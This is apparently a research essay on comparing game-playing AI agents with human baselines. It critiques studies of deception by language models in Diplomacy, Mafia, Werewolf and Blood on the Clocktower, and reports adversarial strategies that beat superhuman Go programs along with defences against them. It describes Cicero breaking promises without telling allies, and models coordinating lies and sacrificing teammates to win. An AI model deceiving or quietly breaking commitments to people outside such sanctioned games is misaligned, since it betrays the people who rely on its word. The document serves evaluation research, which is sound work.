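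For some agents, evaluators can compare each message with a recorded plan. Cicero chooses its intended moves and then writes messages to fit them, so most of its messages match its plan when it sends them. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest for this reason, while acknowledging that some messages contradicted its plans. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. It can promise support, choose a different move a minute later and never tell its ally. The ally loses as much as it would from a lie, but evaluators who compared each message with the plan behind it would find no discrepancy.

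A language model that plays without a separate planning program may leave no such record. An evaluator could ask it to enter its intended orders before each message and to label the message as truthful or not, as people did. The procedures would then match, but the model's label is more generated text and may not reflect what led to the message. Being asked could also make the model more honest, as it may for people.

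The fairest comparison available is probably of how people and agents behave, using the same definition of a broken promise for both. The human labels can show how closely broken promises match what people considered lies. If people called only half of their broken promises lies, for example, an evaluator would know not to treat every broken promise by an agent as deception.

### Language models and matched starting positions

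Newer work on language models now uses the human archives directly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* classifies messages by eight negotiation tactics. Its human data are the 4,000 filtered webDiplomacy games and 11,366 messages from ten of the annotated games. An evaluator should compare a model with each group of players separately, because the players in the annotated games were recruited, while the webDiplomacy players were established users of the site. If the two groups differ from each other as much as the model differs from either, the results don't show that the model negotiates unusually.

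Tactics are also harder to label than moves. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), which supplied the labels for the annotated games, the first round of annotation was consistent enough to use for only one of four categories. The researchers then simplified the categories and trained experts to relabel the messages. They also left out very short messages, which changes the measured rate of each tactic. If 300 of a person's 1,000 messages are too short to count and the other 700 include 70 threats, the rate of threats is 10% instead of 7%. The evaluator should apply the same cut-off to the language model, which may write hardly any short messages.

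*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) replays the starting positions of 82 human games with AI players only. Because the positions match, neither the human games nor the AI games can look more cooperative just by starting in situations that favour alliances. An evaluator can also compare the two versions of each game directly, which reduces the effect of differences between positions.

But replacing every player changes the opponents as well as the player under study. If alliances last longer in the AI games, the models may be more loyal, or they may face fewer attacks and temptations. The results describe a group of AI players, and DORA's scores show that an agent can perform very differently among its own copies than among other players. An evaluator has to put an agent in a game with people to learn how it treats them.

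Standard Diplomacy games all begin from the same position, so an evaluator can match an agent's game to a recorded one by giving the agent the same country or by starting it partway through the recorded game. An agent that starts partway through would need the earlier orders and messages, because the players already have a history of promises and grudges. Even then, it would be taking over alliances that someone else had made. If it broke one, an evaluator could not be sure that it would have betrayed an ally it had chosen itself.

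## Can Werewolf and Mafia transcripts measure an agent's deception against people's?

Diplomacy players choose whether to lie, so evaluators need labels to find the lies. In Mafia and Werewolf, the rules assign some players to deceive the rest, and the list of roles identifies them. An evaluator can hide that list, ask someone to pick out the deceivers from transcripts, and treat a low success rate as a sign of good deception.

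Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used this method to compare a language model with people and concluded that the model deceives better. Their sample is too small, and the two sets of games too different, to support that conclusion.

### A detector reads both kinds of game

The researchers had copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play 35 games of Mafia among themselves. Each game had two mafia members and eight bystanders, or villagers, without special powers. Games began with a day, and players had two and a half minutes to talk before each vote. Agents could send messages at any time, as in a group chat, instead of taking turns.

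The human games came from a public collection of 44, played by 460 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Kao and colleagues dropped 16 games in which people failed to vote or had technical problems, which left 28.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, was the detector. It read each game up to a given day, without the announcements of eliminated players' roles, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one of them was mafia. The last column gives the success rate of guessing at random in a ten-player game after ruling out the players killed at night, who must be bystanders.

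| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 52% |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52.3%) | 51 of 87 (58.6%) | |

The detector named both mafia members in 8.1% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones.

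### Chance could explain the gap

The 198 transcripts come from 63 games, because each game appears once for every day it lasted. A mafia member who slips up on the first day may look guilty in all the later transcripts. The evaluator should therefore count games, as in the first row. If GPT-4o and people were equally easy to detect, a first-day gap of at least this size would occur about 22% of the time. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the overall gap would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37).

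The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that on the first day the detector identified both mafia members in three human games and in none of the GPT-4o games. If there were no real difference, a split that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. A study would need about 160 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points, and about 950 of each for a gap of 6 points.

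The number of players accounts for part of the difference. The human games had between 7 and 12 players and averaged 9.5, and guessing is easier with fewer players. Kao and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at 40.3% for the human games and 37.8% for the GPT-4o games. Subtracting these rates reduces the overall gap from about 6 points to about 4.

The paper also describes the detector as consistently better than chance, but on the first day it did worse than chance on the GPT-4o games. Its first-day results for both the GPT-4o games and the human games are within one standard error of chance. If the detector can't identify the mafia in either set of games, its results can't show whether GPT-4o or people hid better.

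On day four the order reverses, and people are harder to detect. That row is based on 17 unusual games. Under these rules, a ten-player game reaches a fourth day only if the players have already voted out one of the two mafia members, so the deception has partly failed. The detector's input omits the announcement of that player's role, but what the others say the next day may reveal it.

### Other explanations for a lower detection rate

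GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's. GPT-4o also sent more messages, so one of its games contains roughly 29,500 words and a human game about 430. Kao and colleagues concluded that the long transcripts had not overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each extra day adds a vote and usually a death as well as more conversation, and the detector's written explanations cite all three. An evaluator could test whether the conversation matters by giving the detector only the votes and deaths. If it did just as well, the experiment would have measured how the mafia voted rather than how well they lied.

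The bystanders matter as much as the mafia, because detection depends on which players stand out. Ten copies of one model tend to write more alike than ten strangers, who differ in how much they type and how seriously they take the game, so a mafia member among the copies can blend in without skill. The detector may also have learned more in training about how human mafia behave than about how language models do.

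Kao and colleagues define everything a mafia member says as a lie, even a greeting. The detection rate therefore measures how well players conceal their role, whether by lying or by saying little.

The human baseline is weak too. The players were crowdworkers, so payment influenced who took part, and more than a third of their games were unusable. Some may never have played Mafia before. A larger study with the same result would show that GPT-4o hides better than players like these, but not that it deceives better than people in general.

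### What a fair test needs

Agents and people should play the same game, with the same number of players, roles, voting rules and time to talk. They should also write about the same amount, so an evaluator could cap the words each player may use per day. The people should be experienced, and the report should say how many games they had played. Regulars from a Mafia forum or club would be better than crowdworkers.

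Human and machine detectors should read the same transcripts, since they may notice different things. Du and Zhang (2024) give some evidence for this in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, where they made one language model the sheriff, a player who sums up the discussion and advises the others how to vote. Human players rated the sheriff 34% more reliable than the other players, while copies of the same model rated it only 5% more reliable. Yet people changed their votes to follow it 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the copies. Only eight students took part, playing five games each, so these numbers are rough.

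The unit of analysis should be the game. If a detector reads several days of one game, the evaluator can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole games, so that a long game doesn't count as several independent results.

Keeping the other players similar would help even more. An agent playing mafia among human bystanders has to deceive the same kind of listener as a person playing mafia among similar bystanders.

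### One language model among people

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) came close to this design in *Time to Talk*. They ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people, most of whom played more than once, and put one agent in each game. The agent was based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and used one prompt to decide when to speak and another to decide what to say. Kao and colleagues later adapted this method for their own agents.

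The agent sent 4.3 messages per day of play, compared with 4.5 for people. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, and people's averaged 4.2. The difference is still clear but far smaller than 110 against 6, because the researchers told the agent to write short, casual messages and limited their length. Length affects the players as well as any later detector, since the people who talked most were the most likely to be voted out.

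Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander. But if roles were assigned at random, the agent would have been mafia in only about five games, too few to judge its deception.

Players knew that one of the others was an AI, and when asked after each game, 59.6% identified it correctly. A random guess among about seven other players would be right 15% of the time, so people found the agent about four times as often as chance would predict, although the study describes them as struggling to detect it. The question also measures whether the agent passes as human, not whether it hides its role, since a player can recognize the AI without knowing whether it is mafia.

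The published logs include every vote, so an evaluator could count how often human bystanders voted against the agent when it was mafia, and how often they voted against human mafia members in the same games. With several hundred games and a stronger model, comparing the two rates would be a good measure of how well the agent deceives relative to people.

### Correcting win rates for role, table size and team

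Other studies measure success by wins. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that combines a language model with a smaller network. The language model proposes three possible statements or actions, and the network, trained by trial and error, chooses one. They recruited 160 people to test the agent in seven-player games with two werewolves. Of these, 140 formed 20 groups of seven, and each group played 30 games. In some games all seven people played, and in others an AI agent replaced one of them.

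| One player in a game with six people | Wins as a villager | Wins as a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 38% | 66% |

Xu and colleagues call the trained agent's play human-level. But each figure comes from about 100 games, so the difference between the agent and a person has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the agent could be noticeably better or worse than the participants. The participants earned $10 an hour and had to be adults fluent in English, but Xu and colleagues don't mention requiring them to know Werewolf. Participants also knew which player was the AI, which may have changed how much they trusted it.

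An agent's overall win rate depends on how often it plays as a werewolf. In the table, people won 66% of their games as werewolves and 38% as villagers. An agent that matched them in each role would win 49% overall if it were a werewolf in 40 of 100 games, but 44% if it were a werewolf in 20. The study's overall figures come from games in which each agent was a werewolf half the time. The trained agent won 52% with that split, but would win about 45% with random roles, because it would be a werewolf in only two games out of seven.

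Role also affects measures other than wins. Du and Zhang found that every model they tested earned less trust as a werewolf than in other roles, so a model's average trust across all roles would partly reflect how often it played werewolf.

The number of players has a less obvious effect on how often the mafia win. Under Kao and colleagues' rules, if every vote removed a random player, two mafia members would win 77% of seven-player games, 84% of eight-player games, 70% of nine-player games and 78% of ten-player games. An eighth player helps the mafia because each vote is less likely to remove one of them, but a ninth hurts them because the town gets an extra vote before the mafia make up half the remaining players. An agent that mostly played eight-player games would therefore look like a better deceiver than equally skilled people who mostly played nine-player games.

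An evaluator can correct for both by comparing each game with the human result in the same situation:

*adjusted result = (1/N) × Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ)*

Here *N* is the number of games, *rᵢ* is 1 if the agent won game *i* and 0 if it lost, and *pᵢ* is the share of games that people win with the same role, number of players and rules. An agent that does as well as people scores zero. To measure deception, the evaluator should include only the games in which the agent was mafia or a werewolf.

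Teams are harder to correct for because everyone on a side wins or loses together. Replacing one person at a time, as Xu and colleagues did, measures what a single player adds, but the six others dilute the effect, so detecting it takes many games. Filling a whole side with copies of one agent shows differences between agents more clearly, but it also measures how well the copies work together, and working together may be easier for them than for a group of people.

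Even a corrected win rate depends on choosing whom to kill and vote for, as well as on lying. Before training, the language model tended to kill the same player, Player 0, on the first night. A doctor who noticed this could have saved that player, however convincing the werewolves were. In games against copies of the trained agent, training raised the win rate as a werewolf from 61% to 70%. About five of those nine points came from better choices of whom to kill and vote for, and about four from better statements, though each figure has a margin of error of several points.

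Mirakhor (2026) addresses this problem with AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on Among Us, a video game with hidden impostors. It covers more than 8,700 games and 21 families of language models. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, which gives separate measures of deception, detection and influence. An evaluator could ask human players the same questions and measure how much a deceiver's statement changed listeners' beliefs. The questions might make people more suspicious, so the evaluator would need to ask the same ones at the same points in human and AI games.

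### Scoring a model against winning players

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) use their dataset WereBench, which contains more than 80 games from a Chinese television programme, with 48 players and over 100 hours of video. They chose television because an earlier collection from online servers included disconnections, idle talk and random play. WereBench's players are therefore better than crowdworkers, but a producer picked them and they were performing for an audience.

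Each question puts the model in the position of the most valuable player on the winning side at an important moment, with only the public information available at that time. The model chooses among nine options, and the correct one describes what the player did. In one example, a werewolf has to tell a partner what to do without the villagers noticing.

| Model | All speech questions | Deception questions | Same vote as the winning player |
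|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 52.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 23.3% | 36.4% |

Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as close to random, but random guessing among nine options would score 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers used the same model to write the questions and the wrong answers. People checked them, but the model may still recognize its own wrong answers more easily.

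A high score shows that a model recognizes what a successful player did, but not that it could invent the lie itself or that anyone would believe it. The scoring also treats the winner's choices as correct, so a reckless bluff counts as the right answer if it worked because the opponents were careless. Sound bluffs from lost games never appear. The study also doesn't report how well people do on the test. Experienced players would surely disagree with the winner on some questions, so the human score could be well below 100%, and 72% could be above or below it. A few dozen players who hadn't seen the programme could provide that baseline.

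In one experiment, Song and colleagues rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries to see whether persuasive wording was misleading the models. This raised DeepSeek-R1's scores on votes and hidden roles by about 7% and lowered its scores on the speech questions by about 6%. To deal with differences in message length, an evaluator could rewrite human and AI Mafia games in the same way, at equal length, before giving them to a detector. The rewriting might remove real signs of lying, so the detector should read the original versions too.

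### What current models do in Blood on the Clocktower

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The best recent evidence comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf where every player has a special role and some of the information players receive is false. A good team tries to execute the Demon, who leads a secret evil team and kills someone each night. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games, run for about $20,000, in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team.

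GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning 92% of games between them. Some deceptions were elaborate. In one game, an evil player who could help the team even when dead suggested that the Demon accuse them. The Demon did so while claiming to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. The good team executed the accused player, and a good player then used a special power to confirm that the executed player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

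In another game, an evil player who would become the Demon if the current Demon died joined the villagers in calling for his execution. She also persuaded them to execute a good player next if the game continued. Her private reasoning shows that she had planned this.

These games show that current models can coordinate a lie over several days, adapt it and sacrifice a teammate for it. The overall ranking is a weaker measure of which model lies best, because it combines play on the good and evil teams. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article about Patel's results, that OpenAI's models lead because of their play on the good team, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil team, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly level.

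Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, illustrates the problem. Each match consists of mirrored games, and the site lists win rates for each side. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi wins 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo wins 88% as good and 58% as evil. Kimi looks like the better deceiver and MiMo the better detective. However, Kimi has played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so the difference in their win rates as evil could be chance.

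Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* likewise reports results by role, for a Werewolf contest between seven models. According to The Decoder, each pair played ten games per role, so a 50% win rate in one role has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

None of these rankings includes people. A model may win as evil because it lies well or because the models on the good team are too trusting, and an evaluator can't tell which without human games. The evaluator also can't tell how unusual the best plays are. Experienced Clocktower players may routinely sacrifice a teammate to make the Demon look honest, or they may rarely manage it.

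Blanco reports that the project's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning. An evaluator could remove the reasoning and the roles, then ask experienced players to name the Demon at the end of each day. The same players could do the same with transcripts of human games that used the same roles and rules, which would show whether they catch the models less often than they catch people.

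## What can human records say about an agent that is stronger than people or plays unlike them?

Human baselines are most informative when an agent wins about as often as people do and makes similar choices. Many agents do neither. The best chess and Go programs beat every human opponent, and some agents make moves that nobody in the archive made. For these agents, evaluators may lack human opponents strong enough to measure them against, or human games from the positions they reach.

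### Where the human scale ends

By the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%. In 300 games against opponents that much weaker, an agent drops about three points, and its estimated rating depends almost entirely on those three. The standard error is about 100 Elo points, compared with 20 for 300 games between equals. An agent that drops three points has an estimated lead of 798, and one that drops a single point has an estimated lead of 990, so a game lost to a failed internet connection could affect the result more than a real improvement in play. If the agent wins every game, the formula gives no finite estimate.

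A program that wins every game against people can't be rated precisely from those games, so researchers rate very strong programs against other programs. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* gives an example from Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Master won all its games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and other leading professionals. A few months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat Master 89–11, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Either program would presumably have won nearly every game against Ke Jie, so no practical number of games against people could have revealed the difference.

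A rating above the human range may depend on very few games with people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the strength of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in several steps:

1. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world. The researchers assumed that it was at least 400 points stronger than the best human, whose rating was 3845.
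2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger than the first, and an early KataGo was slightly stronger than that version.
3. Games between versions of KataGo, with some extrapolation to larger amounts of search, connected the early version to the current one.

With 512 simulated continuations per move, the current KataGo had an estimated Elo rating of about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. But only the 20 games in the first step involved people. As the researchers acknowledge, 20 straight wins support a win rate of at least 83%, not the 90% or more that they assumed. Under the Elo formula, an 83% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 280 points. In the later steps, the researchers also assume that a program's lead over other programs holds against people.

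KataGo is clearly stronger than people in ordinary games, but the 600-point figure was not measured against them. It is safer to report such results as a lower bound, along with the number of games against people that support it. For example, a hundred straight wins would support a lead of at least 570 points over those opponents.

### Positions that nobody in the archive reached

Even a weak agent can leave the range of human records. One strange move can lead to a position that no person has faced, and every later position in the game may be unfamiliar too. A model of human play still gives a probability for each move there, but it is extrapolating from different positions, and its output doesn't show how well supported each estimate is.

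The agent's own play may also change in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested language models on three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of master games. The second set came from playing 20 random half-moves from the start and discarding any position found in the database. The third set had pieces placed on random squares.

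The models played worse and proposed illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, they did about as well on the third set as a player choosing legal moves at random. Models with more reasoning did better. Random positions may also be harder in other ways, but the rules for legal moves are the same in all three sets, so the illegal moves are good evidence that unfamiliarity matters. An evaluator who compares an agent with people only in common openings could therefore overestimate how human its later play is.

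A simple check is to calculate how many of the agent's positions the archive covers:

*coverage = positions with at least m close matches / all positions examined*

Exact matches are too rare in chess, so the evaluator might count two positions as close if they have the same pieces and nearly the same pawn structure. In poker, close situations could be in the same betting round, with similar shared cards, stacks and pot size. In Diplomacy, they could have the same surviving powers, similar numbers of supply centres and the same recent attacks. The evaluator should choose the definition of "close" and the minimum number of matches, *m*, before looking at the agent's games.

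The result means little without a human figure for comparison, so the evaluator should withhold some human games from the archive and calculate their coverage in the same way. Suppose 58% of the positions in those games have at least ten close matches in the archive, but only 22% of the agent's positions do. Most of the comparison would then depend on extrapolation, so the evaluator should report results for covered and uncovered positions separately.

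The evaluator can also test the extrapolation directly by showing people of the relevant rating a few hundred positions the archive doesn't cover and asking what they would play. If a human model matches 55% of people's moves in ordinary positions but only 35% in these, a low probability for the agent's move is weak evidence that people wouldn't play it.

### Reading an unlikely move

A likelihood test can identify moves that people seldom make, but it doesn't show whether those moves are good or bad. To judge their quality, an evaluator needs a strong engine in chess or Go, or a solver in poker.

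| | Good according to the engine | Bad according to the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Likely for people | An ordinary good move, such as recapturing a piece | An ordinary blunder, such as taking a pawn and overlooking a threat |
| Unlikely for people | AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol | A machine-specific error, such as KataGo letting an opponent capture a huge ring of its stones |

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised him and the commentators, and players still discuss it as an exceptionally strong idea. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who treated every unlikely move as a mistake would have counted this one against the program.

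People also make unlikely moves, so a single one proves little. Suppose the evaluator calls a move unlikely if the human model gives it less than a 1% chance of being played, and bad if it reduces the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. In withheld human games, 3% of moves might be unlikely, and half of those might be bad. If 9% of an agent's moves are unlikely and nearly all of them are good, the agent probably has knowledge or calculating ability that those people lack. If nearly all are bad, it probably has weaknesses that they don't share.

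A move can also be rare because of fashion. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was popular among professionals and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized it, and it soon disappeared from professional play. An agent that played the move would look inhuman when compared with records from the years that followed, but not with records from 1990.

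The engine can be wrong too. When KataGo lost a ring of stones, its estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. An evaluator using KataGo would therefore have rated the losing moves as good, and a second program with a similar design might make the same error. One safeguard is to compare the engine's ratings with the results. If an agent keeps losing games in which the engine finds no bad moves, the engine is rating some bad moves as good.

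### Superhuman programs that lose to simple strategies

KataGo lost these games to an opponent that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained only to beat it. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used the copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings. At first it won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick and trained the opponent again. In all, its training used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

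The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. But it was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

People could also learn the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

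*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each program.

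| Defence | Wins for earlier attackers | Wins for a new attacker at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | None for the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5%, with much less search by the program | 78% |

The vision transformer, with half this much search, was only about as good as the best humans, while KataGo was far stronger. But all three programs often lost to new forms of the same ring strategy. People find these variations easy to handle once they know the idea.

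The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that one new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move, but 27% at 65,536. *ResTNet* (2024) found that a network combining the old design with a transformer greatly reduced the attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

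### Average strength and worst-case reliability

These defeats are consistent with KataGo's high rating, because few of the opponents it was rated against had looked for this weakness. Suppose an agent scores 99% against ordinary opponents but only 10% against people who know a winning trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows the trick, the agent's average score is still 98.1%. If every opponent learns it, the average falls to 10%, although the agent hasn't changed.

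A long human record can therefore fail to show a serious weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, both as an opponent and to analyse games, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. An archive of ordinary games can support a claim about how often an agent loses to players like those in the archive, but not about how often it would lose to someone who had studied it for months.

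Tseng and colleagues propose three separate measures of reliability: whether anyone can make the agent commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and how well it can overcome a weakness by thinking for longer, which they consider more speculative. Only the first compares the agent with people, and it requires judging individual blunders as well as counting wins.

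### Unfamiliar play that people can learn

Some unusual play reflects ideas that people can learn. The best evidence from chess is an experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero had learned chess without any human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected. They kept only the patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

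Each pattern corresponded to a set of chess positions. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back and regrouped on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation of the patterns, and attempted new positions based on the same patterns.

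Before studying the solutions, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%). Afterwards, they found it in 24 of 51 (47%). All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 patterns tested, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 positions per pattern, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance alone would not usually produce an improvement this big. But there was no comparison group, so the new positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for less natural moves. The experiment shows that at least a few of the world's best players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar choices.

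AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. An agent that has never seen a human game may therefore still use many of the same ideas.

Professional Go players improved after strong programs became available. *Computers and chess masters* reports that players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers who had access did. This is evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

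The style of play changed as well. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then stayed above its earlier level, closer to that of strong programs. But the rise began after 2008, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. Beheim found only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves.

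When an agent makes a good move that people would be unlikely to play, an evaluator should check it against both old and recent games, because human play changes. If the move is unlikely in both, the evaluator has a stronger case that the agent has learned something people have not.

### When there is no trusted judge

No engine can reliably measure how good a Diplomacy message is. A model of human play might show that few people would have sent a particular message, but that message could be a clever proposal, a clumsy mistake or just an unusual phrasing.

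Evaluators can judge such messages by their effects. Software could randomly replace some of the agent's messages, before they are sent, with messages that an experienced player wrote for the same situation. If recipients agree to the agent's proposals more often than to the expert's, the agent's messages are more persuasive in those games. Players should consent to this beforehand, and the evaluator should measure honesty separately, because a successful lie would score well. Alternatively, several experts could rate the messages without knowing who wrote them. If the experts often disagree, a small difference between the average ratings of human and agent messages means little.

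Evaluators can also describe how an agent differs from people without deciding which is better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used an existing dataset of 411 people who made 129,087 choices in 300-round games against 15 simple programs, each with patterns that an attentive player could exploit. Four language models then made 90,000 choices each under conditions as similar as possible to the human games.

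Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against opponents with fixed patterns. They discovered the patterns sooner, but people who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these opponents. People also did little better than chance against the next two most complex, but these three models won noticeably more often. The fourth model, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as games went on.

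To explain these results, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves short programs. Each program had to predict a player's next choice from the earlier rounds. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also use the opponent's previous move. Suppose an opponent follows the cycle rock, paper, scissors 90% of the time. Each move is equally common overall, so counting moves doesn't help predict the next one. A player who notices what usually follows each move can win about 90% of rounds.

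The researchers then tested whether each program could predict the other players. They first readjusted its numerical settings so that a poor result would reflect a difference in how the players chose, not just a difference such as how fast they learned. The program for people predicted every language model less well than that model's own program did, but it predicted people better than the models' programs did. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another well.

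This is good evidence that people and language models played differently, but weaker evidence about how either thinks, because, as the researchers acknowledge, different processes can produce the same choices. The human program also describes average play, and experts might use more complex patterns. Memory may explain part of the gap too, since people saw each result once and had to remember it, while the language models probably had the earlier rounds in their prompts.

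The same method could work for negotiation. An evaluator could label each Diplomacy message as a proposal, threat, promise or question, then fit one model to people's sequences of labels and another to the agent's. If each model also predicted the other set of sequences well, the agent and people would be negotiating in similar ways, at least as far as those labels could distinguish.

### Substitutes for a human baseline

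When human records run out, evaluators can use other standards. Each answers a useful question but leaves open a related one about people.

| Substitute | Question it answers | Human question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | How much could a perfect opponent win from the agent? | How much would people actually win? |
| Solvers | How close is the agent's play to equilibrium? | Does it do better than people against human opponents? |
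| Graded bots | Which fixed programs can the agent beat? | Which people could it beat? |
| Adversarial search | Can an attacker with a given budget find a winning strategy? | Would people find that strategy, or be able to learn it? |

Exploitability, the average amount an agent would lose to a perfect opponent, is the best guarantee when it can be calculated. Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1 points per round. People might take hundreds of rounds to notice such a small bias. In Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. An attacker that beats the agent provides a lower bound, because a perfect opponent would do at least as well.

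Solvers are most useful in poker, as in the GTO Wizard benchmark, though an agent that plays close to equilibrium won't necessarily win more against people. Graded bots, like those Li and colleagues use in BotzoneBench, measure progress well, but only up to the level of the strongest bot.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts two kinds of adversarial search. One trains attackers at length, while the other, MADRID, is faster, needs no training, and looks for many different situations in which an agent fails. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a search that finds none may simply have been poor. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which several defenders seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, but the final attacker beat every defender. Evaluators should therefore report how much computing power the search used and how many separate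 attempts they made.

After the search, an evaluator could also test the agent against people, giving one group of players time to look for weaknesses on their own and showing another group the attacker's games. Comparing both groups' results with those of unprepared players would show how easily people find the weakness and how easily they learn to exploit it.
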